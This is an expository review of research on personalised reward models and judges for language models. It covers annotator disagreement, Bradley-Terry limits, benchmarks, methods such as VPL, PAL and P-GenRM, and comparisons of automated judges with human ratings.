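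Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of where the ceiling is. Two randomly chosen users agree on a pair with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never more than max(q, 1 − q). In the example above they would agree 76% of the time, four points below the ceiling. More generally, if two annotators agree at an average rate a, the ceiling lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

In the 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers of news summaries agreed 66.9% of the time, which puts the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy between 66.9% and 79%. The ceiling is 66.9% if labellers were either unanimous or evenly split on each pair of summaries, and 79% if they split in the same proportion on every pair. The reward model's accuracy was 66.5%, so it could have been almost at the ceiling or more than 12 points below it.

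### What a Bradley-Terry model learns from two groups

Suppose 70% of users always prefer answer A and 30% always prefer B. A Bradley-Terry model learns a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It would learn the same gap if everyone preferred A and 30% of the labels were mistakes. If the two groups were equally large, the gap would be zero, the same as if every user were indifferent between the answers.

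The average loss on this pair can't fall below 0.61, whereas a model that knew each user's group could bring it close to zero. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao et al., 2025) proves more generally that when a population mixes groups with different preferences, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that remains however flexible the model is.

The scores also don't reflect how much an answer matters to each group. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the users have high incomes and prefer other content, the reward model will score an answer that omits the grant ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than one that mentions it. The gap would be the same even if the other 20% needed the information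 to afford college.

With three or more answers, the scores can even go against the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. (The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up.)

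Suppose 60% of users like detail, so they rank a long answer first, a short one second and a single line last. The other 40% dislike long answers and rank the short one first, the single line second and the long one last. The long answer beats each alternative 60% of the time. The short answer beats the long one only 40% of the time, but it always beats the single line, so its average win rate is 70% and the reward model scores it highest. The reward model therefore picks the short answer over the long one, which is right for only 40% of users. A judge that knew nothing about individual users could be right for 60% by picking the long answer.

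Pooling preference data can misrepresent the population as well as the individual. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) reports that reward learning that ignores differences between users gives a biased estimate even of their average preference.

### Telling disagreement from careless labels

Random labelling errors average out as data grows, so it matters how much of the disagreement in a dataset is error. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous labels are not enough to determine this. An even split looks the same whether it comes from two camps with fixed tastes, from people choosing at random, or from people who have no preference but must pick something.

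Asking the same people twice reveals whether there are camps. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let τ be the variance, across people, of each person's average choice. Then

(how often two people disagree) − (how often one person disagrees with their own earlier choice) = τ/2.

Suppose there are two equal camps with opposite favourites, and people choose their camp's favourite 80% of the time. Two different people disagree 50% of the time, and one person asked twice disagrees with themselves 32% of the time. The difference is 0.18, so τ is 0.36. A judge can be right about a user's choice 80% of the time if it knows their camp, but only 50% of the time if it doesn't. If people chose at random, both disagreement rates would be 50% and τ would be zero.

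Researchers rarely ask people to judge the same pair of answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged 75 pairs of answers to their own questions after three days. They made the same choice 68% of the time, rising to 74% where their first preference had been strong and falling to 59% where it had been slight. Even a judge that knew these people perfectly could not have predicted every choice. But the sample is small, and nobody else judged the same pairs, so we can't compare how often people disagreed with themselves and with each other.

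More often, several annotators judge each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of this kind and found that annotators favoured different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample of these disagreements, the amount of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. In one pair, someone had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long.

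The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects taste. That seems likely, but a careless label on two answers of very different lengths could also look like a disagreement about length. Repeated labels would therefore be stronger evidence.

Two groups of annotators can also reach opposite verdicts by chance, even if their preferences don't differ. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each MultiPref pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs on which each group was unanimous. If all four people had independently chosen the more popular answer 80% of the time, the figure would have been about 11%.

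Jha also used three open models from 2026 as prompted judges, two from the Qwen3.6 family and one from Gemma 4. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The reason is unclear, but the gap means that a prompted judge's measured accuracy depends partly on who labeled the benchmark.

Existing datasets may understate how much people differ, because the answers in them are too alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using answers written to reflect different values, and found that preferences varied widely within every country. They also had 21 language models generate answers in sets of four. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer that leaned towards traditional values. People can't show a preference for a kind of answer they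 never see, so collecting more pairs of this sort would reveal little. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised that share to 60%.

### Judges rarely recognise contested pairs

A judge could at least signal when people are likely to disagree. In theory, a Bradley-Terry model trained on every annotator's label should give contested pairs a small score gap, but it did not in the *Diverging Preferences* experiments. Single-score reward models were slightly worse than chance at using the gap to identify pairs with strongly opposed preferences. On MultiPref, a judge prompted with the Arena Hard benchmark's template also failed to distinguish contested pairs, declaring a winner on 74% of them and on 73% of pairs where annotators agreed.

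Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict a spread of scores for each answer as well as an average. Given a random contested pair and a random agreed one, the model would identify the contested pair 62% of the time, against 44–46% for ordinary Bradley-Terry models trained on the same dataset. Its judging accuracy was 66.4%, about the same as the best ordinary model's 66.3%. Knowing that people disagree about a pair helps decide when to ask the user a question, but it doesn't show which answer that user prefers.

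### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), released in April, tests judges on individual preferences. It has 2,830 pairs of answers, each for a different user. An existing dataset supplied each user's question, their earlier posts and a list of about five things they wanted the answer to cover. With access to the earlier posts, Gemini 3 Flash (2025) wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them.

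In one case, a bored PhD student asked whether to tell their supervisor. The student's criteria included communication with the supervisor and the effect on productivity. The preferred answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a change of direction. The rejected answer recommends changing the research topic but doesn't address whether to tell the supervisor.

The table shows judging accuracy in per cent. The last column combines the three subject areas, weighted by their numbers of pairs.

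| Judge and date | Type | Arts | Lifestyle | Society | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | Prompted | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 | 74.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | Prompted | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | Prompted | 65.4 | 70.9 | 66.8 | 67.8 |
| InternLM2 7B (2024) | Trained | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2 20B (2024) | Trained | 63.2 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 66.1 |
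| Skywork V2, Llama 3.2 1B (2025) | Trained | 62.1 | 70.8 | 67.9 | 67.3 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B (2025) | Trained | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 | 68.8 |

Gemini had the top score on lifestyle questions, 75.94%, but it may have had an advantage because it wrote the answers. Larger models were not reliably better. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter version scored five points lower than its 7-billion-parameter version, and Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model barely beat a version an eighth of its size. Skywork's 26 million curated pairs gave it a large lead on general benchmarks, but it did not beat the older InternLM2 7B on these questions.

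In the main test, the judges saw only the question and the two answers, without the user profile. These scores therefore reflect how often the answer written for one user also looks better in general. They don't measure how well a judge can use information about a person.

A change that improves an answer for one person often improves it for others too. Telling the PhD student whether to speak to the supervisor, for example, would improve the answer for almost anyone who asked that question. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and use it to explain why the judges beat chance.

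Human annotators also rated the rejected answers slightly lower for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On a scale of 1 to 5, average ratings were 4.89–4.99 for the preferred answers and 4.30–4.72 for the rejected ones. The difference on the user's own criteria was far larger (4.84–4.93 against 1.44–1.49), so the pairs mainly test personal fit. But the claim that they differ only in personal fit is too strong, and a judge could get some of them right on general quality alone.

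Simple classifiers that used only writing style, either common function words or features such as sentence length and punctuation, also reached 61–65% accuracy after training on part of the benchmark, not far below GPT-5.1. However, when Ma and colleagues had another model reword all the answers, the accuracy of six scalar reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so these models probably relied mostly on content.

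The judges erred mainly because they didn't know each user's true criteria. When Gemini 3 Flash received those criteria, it chose correctly on 97.8–99.1% of pairs. Real choices would be harder to predict, since these answers were written to meet or avoid the criteria.

A high score on the benchmark doesn't guarantee answers that suit individual users better, either. Ma and colleagues used six scalar reward models for best-of-N and for reinforcement learning, then had a prompted Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (2024) grade the results against each user's criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these grades was only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. The least accurate of the six models, InternLM2 1.8B, came second with both methods. The correlations were higher than for two earlier personalised benchmarks, but six models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

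### Supplying the user profile

Accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues gave the judge a profile of the user by adding up to ten of the user's relevant earlier posts to the input. They attribute this to training, since ordinary reward models learn from prompts and answers and are not trained to infer what a person's old posts imply about a new question.

Judges may also give too much credit for personal details. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared answers written with and without access to facts about them. On 291 pairs with a strong preference, they chose the answer that used those facts 45% of the time. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model chose it 81% of the time when shown the facts, and seeing them lowered its accuracy from 58.8% to 52.9%. A prompted GPT-5.2 (2025), also shown the facts, scored 58.1%, while always choosing the answer without personal facts would have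 scored 55%. In *Personalized RewardBench*, both answers draw on the user's history, so a judge that simply rewards personal detail has little basis for choosing between them.

Turning the profile into criteria worked better. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model, called a planner, on about 24,000 other questions for which they had the user's posts and the criteria. For each test question, the planner wrote a list of criteria based on the user's posts, and the judge used the list to compare the answers. The judge regained the accuracy it had lost with raw profiles and was often more accurate than with no profile, but it remained well short of Gemini's accuracy with the true criteria.

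Some of the planner's benefit may come from the question rather than the user's profile, because the planner could have learned in training what people who ask such questions usually want. Comparing it with a planner given only the question, or given a different user's posts, would show how much the profile contributed.

Fine-tuning reward models with profiles gave mixed results. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, adding a profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons across five methods. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, adding one made an ordinary Bradley-Terry model less accurate in all three subject areas. The smaller Bradley-Terry model without profiles (69–71%) was still more accurate than the larger one with them (60–62%).

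## Giving reward models information about each user

In experiments by Ma and colleagues, adding a user's old posts to the input did little to improve ordinary reward models. A user's past choices between answers predict their next choices more directly, and several kinds of personalised reward model use them. With three past choices per user, the best of these models agreed with real users 72.7% of the time in one test. An ordinary reward model with no information about the user agreed 67.2% of the time, and three older personalised designs did worse than the ordinary model.

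### Five ways to describe a user

Variational preference learning (VPL) describes each user by a hidden variable, z, which is a short list of numbers. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a network called the encoder turns a few preference pairs labelled by one user into a probability distribution for z. The language-model experiments use between two and eight pairs per user. The reward model then takes a value of z, a prompt and a new answer, and outputs a score. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, except that both scores now depend on z. Training favours values of z that predict the user's choices, and a KL-divergence penalty keeps each user's distribution close to a standard normal one. VPL needs a record of which labels came from the same person, but no names or demographic details.

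PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, builds each user out of shared parts. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, place users and answers in the same space and assume that people prefer the answer closer to their own ideal point. User i's ideal point, aᵢ, is a mixture of K prototypes that all users share:

P(user i prefers A to B) = h(‖f(B) − f(aᵢ)‖² − ‖f(A) − f(aᵢ)‖²), where aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + wᵢ₂p₂ + … + wᵢₖpₖ.

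The p's are the prototypes, and each user has their own weights w, which add up to 1. The learned function f maps items into the space, and h turns the difference in squared distance into a probability, as the Bradley-Terry model does with a difference in scores.

Suppose the space is a single scale of detail from 0 to 10, f leaves positions unchanged, and there are prototypes at 2 and 8. A user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal point of 3.5. A short answer at 3 is closer to that point than a long answer at 6, so the model predicts the user will choose the short answer. If the weights are reversed, the ideal point is 6.5 and the model predicts the long answer. For a new user, PAL keeps f and the prototypes fixed and fits only the weights, which takes far less data than training a reward model for that person.

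Group preference optimisation (GPO) learns from examples without fitting anything new for each user. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) adds a separate network to a language model and trains it on the preferences of several groups. From a few examples of a group's preferences, the network predicts which new answers the group will prefer. The researchers tested GPO on US demographic groups, countries and individual people.

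SynthesizeMe, which Ryan and colleagues introduced in 2025, describes the user in words. A language model reads the user's past choices, suggests reasons for them, and writes a short description of the user's tastes, called a persona. A prompted judge or a trained reward model then receives the persona and the most informative past choices as part of its input.

A fixed persona can miss how a user's tastes change with the situation. Someone may want brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a generative reward model the current question, the candidate answers and three of the user's past choices. For each question, the model writes a new analysis of what the user probably wants, turns it into weighted criteria, and scores each answer against them. For one user, it gave helpfulness and specificity a weight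 of 30 out of 100 on a request for music, and it added a criterion for philosophical engagement on a question about moral responsibility.

The first stage of training used example evaluations written by OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model received one point for favouring the answer the user had chosen, and up to half a point for criteria that matched the user's stated or inferred preferences. A final stage focused on hard pairs.

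P-GenRM can also use the preferences of similar users. It groups people around 50 prototypes by their inferred preferences, finds the most similar users in the same group, and scores the answers as if for each of them. The final score is the user's average score plus the similar users' average score. With eight scores for the user and four for similar users, each similar user's score counts twice as much as each of the user's own.

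### Total pairs, number of users and pairs per user

The size of an ordinary reward model's preference dataset can be measured by the total number of pairs, but for a personalised model it helps to count the users and the pairs per user as well. A dataset of 100,000 pairs could come from 100 people who labelled 1,000 pairs each or from 50,000 people who labelled two each. Pooled data increases only the total, which mainly helps the model learn what makes an answer good for most people. The number of users determines how many different tastes are in the training data, and the pairs from one user show which of those tastes that person has.

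In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that using several prototypes could lower accuracy when each user provided too few comparisons. In another experiment, they simulated 10,000 people for each of several interests, such as art or mathematics, and recorded which statements each person would agree with. Accuracy approached 100% when there were as many prototypes as interests and enough comparisons per person. More prototypes required more comparisons from each new user because there were more weights to fit.

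P-GenRM needed only a few past choices from each user. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena users was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four, so Zhang, Lin and colleagues settled on three.

A longer history could still help, even though a fourth choice brought no improvement. Suppose there are two kinds of user, and people choose their own kind's favourite 80% of the time. A judge that takes a majority vote over a user's past choices identifies their kind correctly 80% of the time after one choice and 90% after three. A fourth choice adds nothing because it can only create a tie, but a fifth raises the figure to 94%. P-GenRM doesn't count votes, so the comparison is loose, but testing it with eight or sixteen choices would be worthwhile. The curve also comes from only 131 users, and its standard errors are about two points.

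The choice of pairs to label also matters, because a pair on which everyone agrees doesn't help distinguish one user from another. In a simulated navigation task, Poddar and colleagues chose the questions expected to reveal the most about z, and got the same performance with half as many questions.

Borrowing from similar users accounted for less than half of P-GenRM's gain on Chatbot Arena users. With 50 prototypes, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 74.3%, but that version also averaged eight scores for the user. Averaging the eight scores alone reached 73.6%, so similar users added 0.7 points, well within the margin of error. On PRISM, a dataset with 720 test users, they added a more convincing 1.8 points. Using only the scores for similar users cut accuracy to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, so other people's tastes were a poor substitute for the user's own choices.

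None of these experiments isolates the effect of the number of users. A useful test would train on more people with fewer pairs each, while keeping the total number of training pairs and the pairs shown for each test user fixed.

### When the model doesn't use the information

A reward model can receive information about the user and still make the same predictions for everyone. Kim and Kim (2026) found that this often happens with VPL in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They simulated users who preferred helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or instruction following, and VPL's z carried no information about the user at any of the three penalty strengths they tried. With Llama 3.1 8B (2024), VPL scored 57.1%, about the same as the 57.4% of a Bradley-Terry model with no user information.

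The training objective allows this. The reward model already receives the full prompt and answers, so it can predict many choices without z. If the encoder gives every user the same standard normal distribution, the KL penalty falls to zero. When choices are noisy and hard to summarise, doing so may be the easiest way to reduce the loss.

Kim and Kim's remedy starts by reversing all of a user's past choices to create an imaginary user with the opposite taste. When VPL works properly, the average value of z for the opposite user is roughly the original with its sign changed, while the uncertainty stays the same. When z has stopped carrying information, reversing the choices has no effect on it. Kim and Kim added a penalty that pushes the encoder towards the sign-reversed pattern, and also changed the encoder and the reward model. Together, these changes raised accuracy on the four tastes to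 62.2%. With only two tastes, they improved on the Bradley-Terry model by just 1.1 points (63.7% against 62.6%).

VPL had looked much better in its original tests. Poddar and colleagues reported 76.4% accuracy for a version built on Llama 2 7B (2023), against 47.2% for the Bradley-Terry model, on simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty. But they had removed the pairs on which those users agreed. A judge that doesn't know the user can hardly beat 50% on the remaining pairs, so the gap is partly due to how they built the test.

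Real data can also leave little for a personalised model to learn. When Chen and colleagues trained PAL on the 2020 comparisons of Reddit summaries, accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. They suspect the cause was the data collection, because the 2020 researchers had kept only labellers who agreed with them often enough and had given everyone a strict rubric. In a dataset of image preferences with similar instructions, people agreed on 94% of the pairs that more than one person had judged. Detailed instructions make labels more consistent, which helps an ordinary reward model, but they also remove the differences that a personalised one needs.

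### Results on real users' choices

PersonalRewardBench, a different benchmark from Personalized RewardBench, uses people's choices between answers to their own prompts. Some of these choices come from Chatbot Arena and the rest from PRISM, in which people from varied backgrounds rated answers during conversations, often about values or controversial subjects. Ryan and colleagues selected difficult cases in which personal taste seemed likely to matter.

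The table shows judging accuracy in per cent, as measured by Zhang, Lin and colleagues. All the trained models are built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Judge | Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024), prompted | None | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | Past choices | 58.5 | 56.2 |
| o3 (April 2025), prompted | None | 64.5 | 56.3 |
| o3, prompted | SynthesizeMe persona | 67.7 | 58.5 |
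| o3, prompted | Past choices, with P-GenRM's method in the prompt | 69.1 | 63.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, trained | None | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| GPO, trained | Past choices | 57.9 | 57.3 |
| VPL, trained | Past choices | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| PAL, trained | Past choices | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| Bradley-Terry, trained | SynthesizeMe persona | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM, trained | Past choices | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, 16 scores for the user and 8 borrowed | Past choices | 75.9 | 68.1 |

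The ordinary Bradley-Terry model beat GPO, VPL and PAL by at least five points on PRISM and nine on Chatbot Arena. It had trained on data from the same two sources, so it had learned preferences that their users tend to share. PAL and GPO train small networks on top of an existing language model, which may have limited how well they learned those shared preferences. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and the original developers might have got better results.

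P-GenRM beats the Bradley-Terry model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. Personal information may not explain the whole gap, since P-GenRM also reasons before judging and was trained on o3's evaluations. A simple check would be to give P-GenRM another user's past choices and measure how far its accuracy falls.

Average accuracy understates how much personalisation can help with less common preferences. Zhang, Lin and colleagues sorted PRISM's data into groups with similar preferences, which ranged from 18 to 930 examples. Giving every group equal weight lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from 63.4% to 60.6%, because the model was less accurate for the smaller groups. P-GenRM's accuracy barely changed, from 65.3% to 65.2%.

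P-GenRM is closer to prompted judges in accuracy. When o3 was given the user's past choices and told to infer a persona and criteria as P-GenRM does, it scored 3.5 points lower than P-GenRM on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points lower on PRISM. Each gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. P-GenRM's lead grows to 6.8 and 4.2 points when it averages 24 scores, but o3 might also have improved with repeated judgments. A newer model than o3, given the same three choices, could well match or beat P-GenRM, though nobody seems to have published the comparison. P-GenRM is more clearly ahead on speed. It judged the Chatbot Arena test in 14 minutes on eight graphics processors, or 23 minutes with 24 scores per answer, while o3 took 86 minutes through a commercial service.

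### Training on one dataset and testing on another

These methods did poorly on Personalized RewardBench, whose answers were written to meet or avoid a user's criteria. Ma and colleagues trained five methods on Chatbot Arena choices, again with Llama 3.1 8B, and gave each a profile of the user. Average scores across the three subject areas, weighted by size, were 66.9% for VPL, 65.7% for GPO, 61.2% for the Bradley-Terry model, 59.9% for SynthesizeMe and 55.7% for PAL. A prompted Gemini 3 Flash (2025) scored 74.8% without a profile, although it had written the answers.

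The test doesn't show how well the methods work when used as intended. Personalized RewardBench has one question per user and no past choices, so Ma and colleagues had to change the methods. VPL received the profile as text. PAL normally fits its weights to a user's choices, but here a small network predicted the weights from the person's five most recent posts. The training personas summarised the questions people had asked on Chatbot Arena, which give little information about the answers they liked.

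The results show that a personalised reward model trained on Chatbot Arena doesn't automatically learn to infer someone's needs from old posts. VPL scored 64.8% without a profile, so most of its accuracy didn't depend on having one. The ranking of methods also changed between the two benchmarks, with VPL and GPO far behind the Bradley-Terry model on PersonalRewardBench but ahead of it here. A developer choosing between these designs would therefore learn more from a small test on their own users than from either benchmark.

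### Judging from a persona

Many evaluations of personalised systems replace the user with a prompted judge, which is given a persona and predicts which answer that person would prefer. Dong, Hu and Collier questioned this practice in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), and their doubts seem reasonable when the persona consists of demographic facts. On a sample of PRISM, o3 was right 62.4% of the time with no user information and 63.3% with demographic details such as age, gender, education and religion. Adding the user's own description of their values gave 63.2%. A persona inferred from past choices gave 64.0%. Combining that persona with the user's stated requirements and ratings of which qualities mattered most gave the best result, 66.2%.

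A writing sample helps a prompted judge recognise a person's style, but less so when a language model wrote the text. Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, gave judges a sample by one author and asked which of two other texts was closer in style. GPT-4.1 (2025) was right 96% of the time when the wrong text was a different kind of writing, and 81% when it was the same kind of writing by someone else. When a language model wrote both texts, only one of them with a sample of the author's work, GPT-4.1 picked that one just 68% of the time. BLEU, a simple measure of shared words and phrases, scored 63%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the errors may have occurred because the model that wrote the texts failed to copy the author's style.

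A test of a judge can use prompted judges' answers as the standard. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested P-GenRM on new users by having it rank six language models and comparing its ranking with one from three prompted judges that had each user's criteria. P-GenRM's average rank correlation was 0.638, against 0.619 for a prompted Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. With six models to rank, that difference equals the smallest possible change in the correlation for one of the three subject areas. The test also doesn't show whether real users would agree with either ranking.

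### The test against human ratings

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (June 2026), Zhang, Liu and August checked automated judges against people. They started with conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. A language model extracted claims about each user, such as "user prefers bullet-points", and human annotators picked out the claims relevant to a new prompt. Five language models then answered each prompt with and without those claims. Three annotators compared the two answers on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the ordinary answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one).

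People rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the ordinary ones, and the average rating was 3.2, just above neutral. All five models gave higher average ratings as judges, and Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) gave the highest, 4.0. Several open models rated answers higher for including phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", but these phrases made almost no difference to the human ratings.

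The judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the human averages. Spearman correlation compares rankings and is 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.38 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.31 for GPT-5.4, 0.18 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.11 for Gemma 4 31B (the last four are from 2026). Reward models trained on the human ratings reached about 0.3, no better than the strongest prompted judges.

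Disagreement between the annotators explains part of this. Their ratings correlated at only 0.325. If all three were equally reliable, a fourth like them would be expected to correlate with their average at about 0.44, which is not far above the best prompted judges. But a judge that had perfectly learned what the annotators had in common would reach about 0.77, so a better reward model still had much to learn. Both estimates are approximate because they apply a formula for ordinary correlations to rankings.

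The experiment was too small to show that training can't work. The annotators compared answers for 80 items and gave 367 sets of ratings, one for each relevant claim. With this little data, a difference between correlations of 0.3 and 0.4 means little. The reward models were also small. Two had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the third was built on ModernBERT, a compact model that can't generate text.

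A more basic problem is that the annotators were not the users. They had to imagine what someone with a certain trait would want, much as a prompted judge does. Their average judgement therefore measures whether a personalised answer seems appropriate to outsiders. Zhang, Liu and August acknowledge that the person receiving the answer should ideally judge it.

The people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers written for them, and they were also lukewarm about personal details. This makes improvements measured only by prompted judges hard to interpret. For example, training Llama 3.1 8B with P-GenRM raised the average rating of its personalised answers from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5, while a 70-billion-parameter version without this training scored 3.16. The raters were GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both 2025), so the users themselves might not have noticed the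 improvement.

Simulated users are also too easy to understand, because they usually have one of a few fixed tastes and follow it consistently. Claims about users that a language model extracted from real conversations were problematic 22 percentage points more often than those from synthetic ones. Often the model had inferred a lasting trait from a single request, for instance that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. In other cases it had treated the details of a fictional cover letter as facts about the user.

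### Checking claims about the user

Training worked much better for spotting these unsupported claims. Zhang, Liu and August had three annotators check 1,983 claims about 77 users, and trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on part of the results. They scored models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that were problematic) with recall (the share of problematic claims that were flagged). RoBERTa scored 0.726, while the best of five prompted models, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.634 even with instructions that described the common errors.

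The reported figures imply that about 35% of the test claims were problematic, so a baseline that flags every claim would score 0.52. No prompted model did much better with the annotators' original instructions. The improved instructions made most models flag far more claims. GPT-5.4 then caught 97% of the problematic ones, but only 46% of its flags were right. RoBERTa caught 93%, and 59% of its flags were right. In a trial with 250 claims, the researchers sent flagged claims back to the original model for correction, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

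Training also made models better at selecting the claims that matter for a given prompt. People considered about 20% of the claims relevant, while prompted models chose 40–60%. For example, the output of Qwen3-4B (2025) gave the user's creativity as a reason to change an answer about musical modes and scales. Reinforcement learning on the human labels raised Qwen3-4B's F1 from 0.417 to 0.641, while the best prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.515. The test used only five prompts, however, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

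Training succeeded at checking claims but not at rating answers, and the amount of data is a likely reason. The researchers had labels for almost 2,000 claims and nearly 4,000 combinations of claim and prompt, but only 367 sets of ratings for the answers. It is also probably easier to learn to judge whether a conversation supports a claim than whether a stranger would like an answer. Agreement between annotators doesn't explain the difference, since it was 0.314 for the claims and 0.310 for the answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
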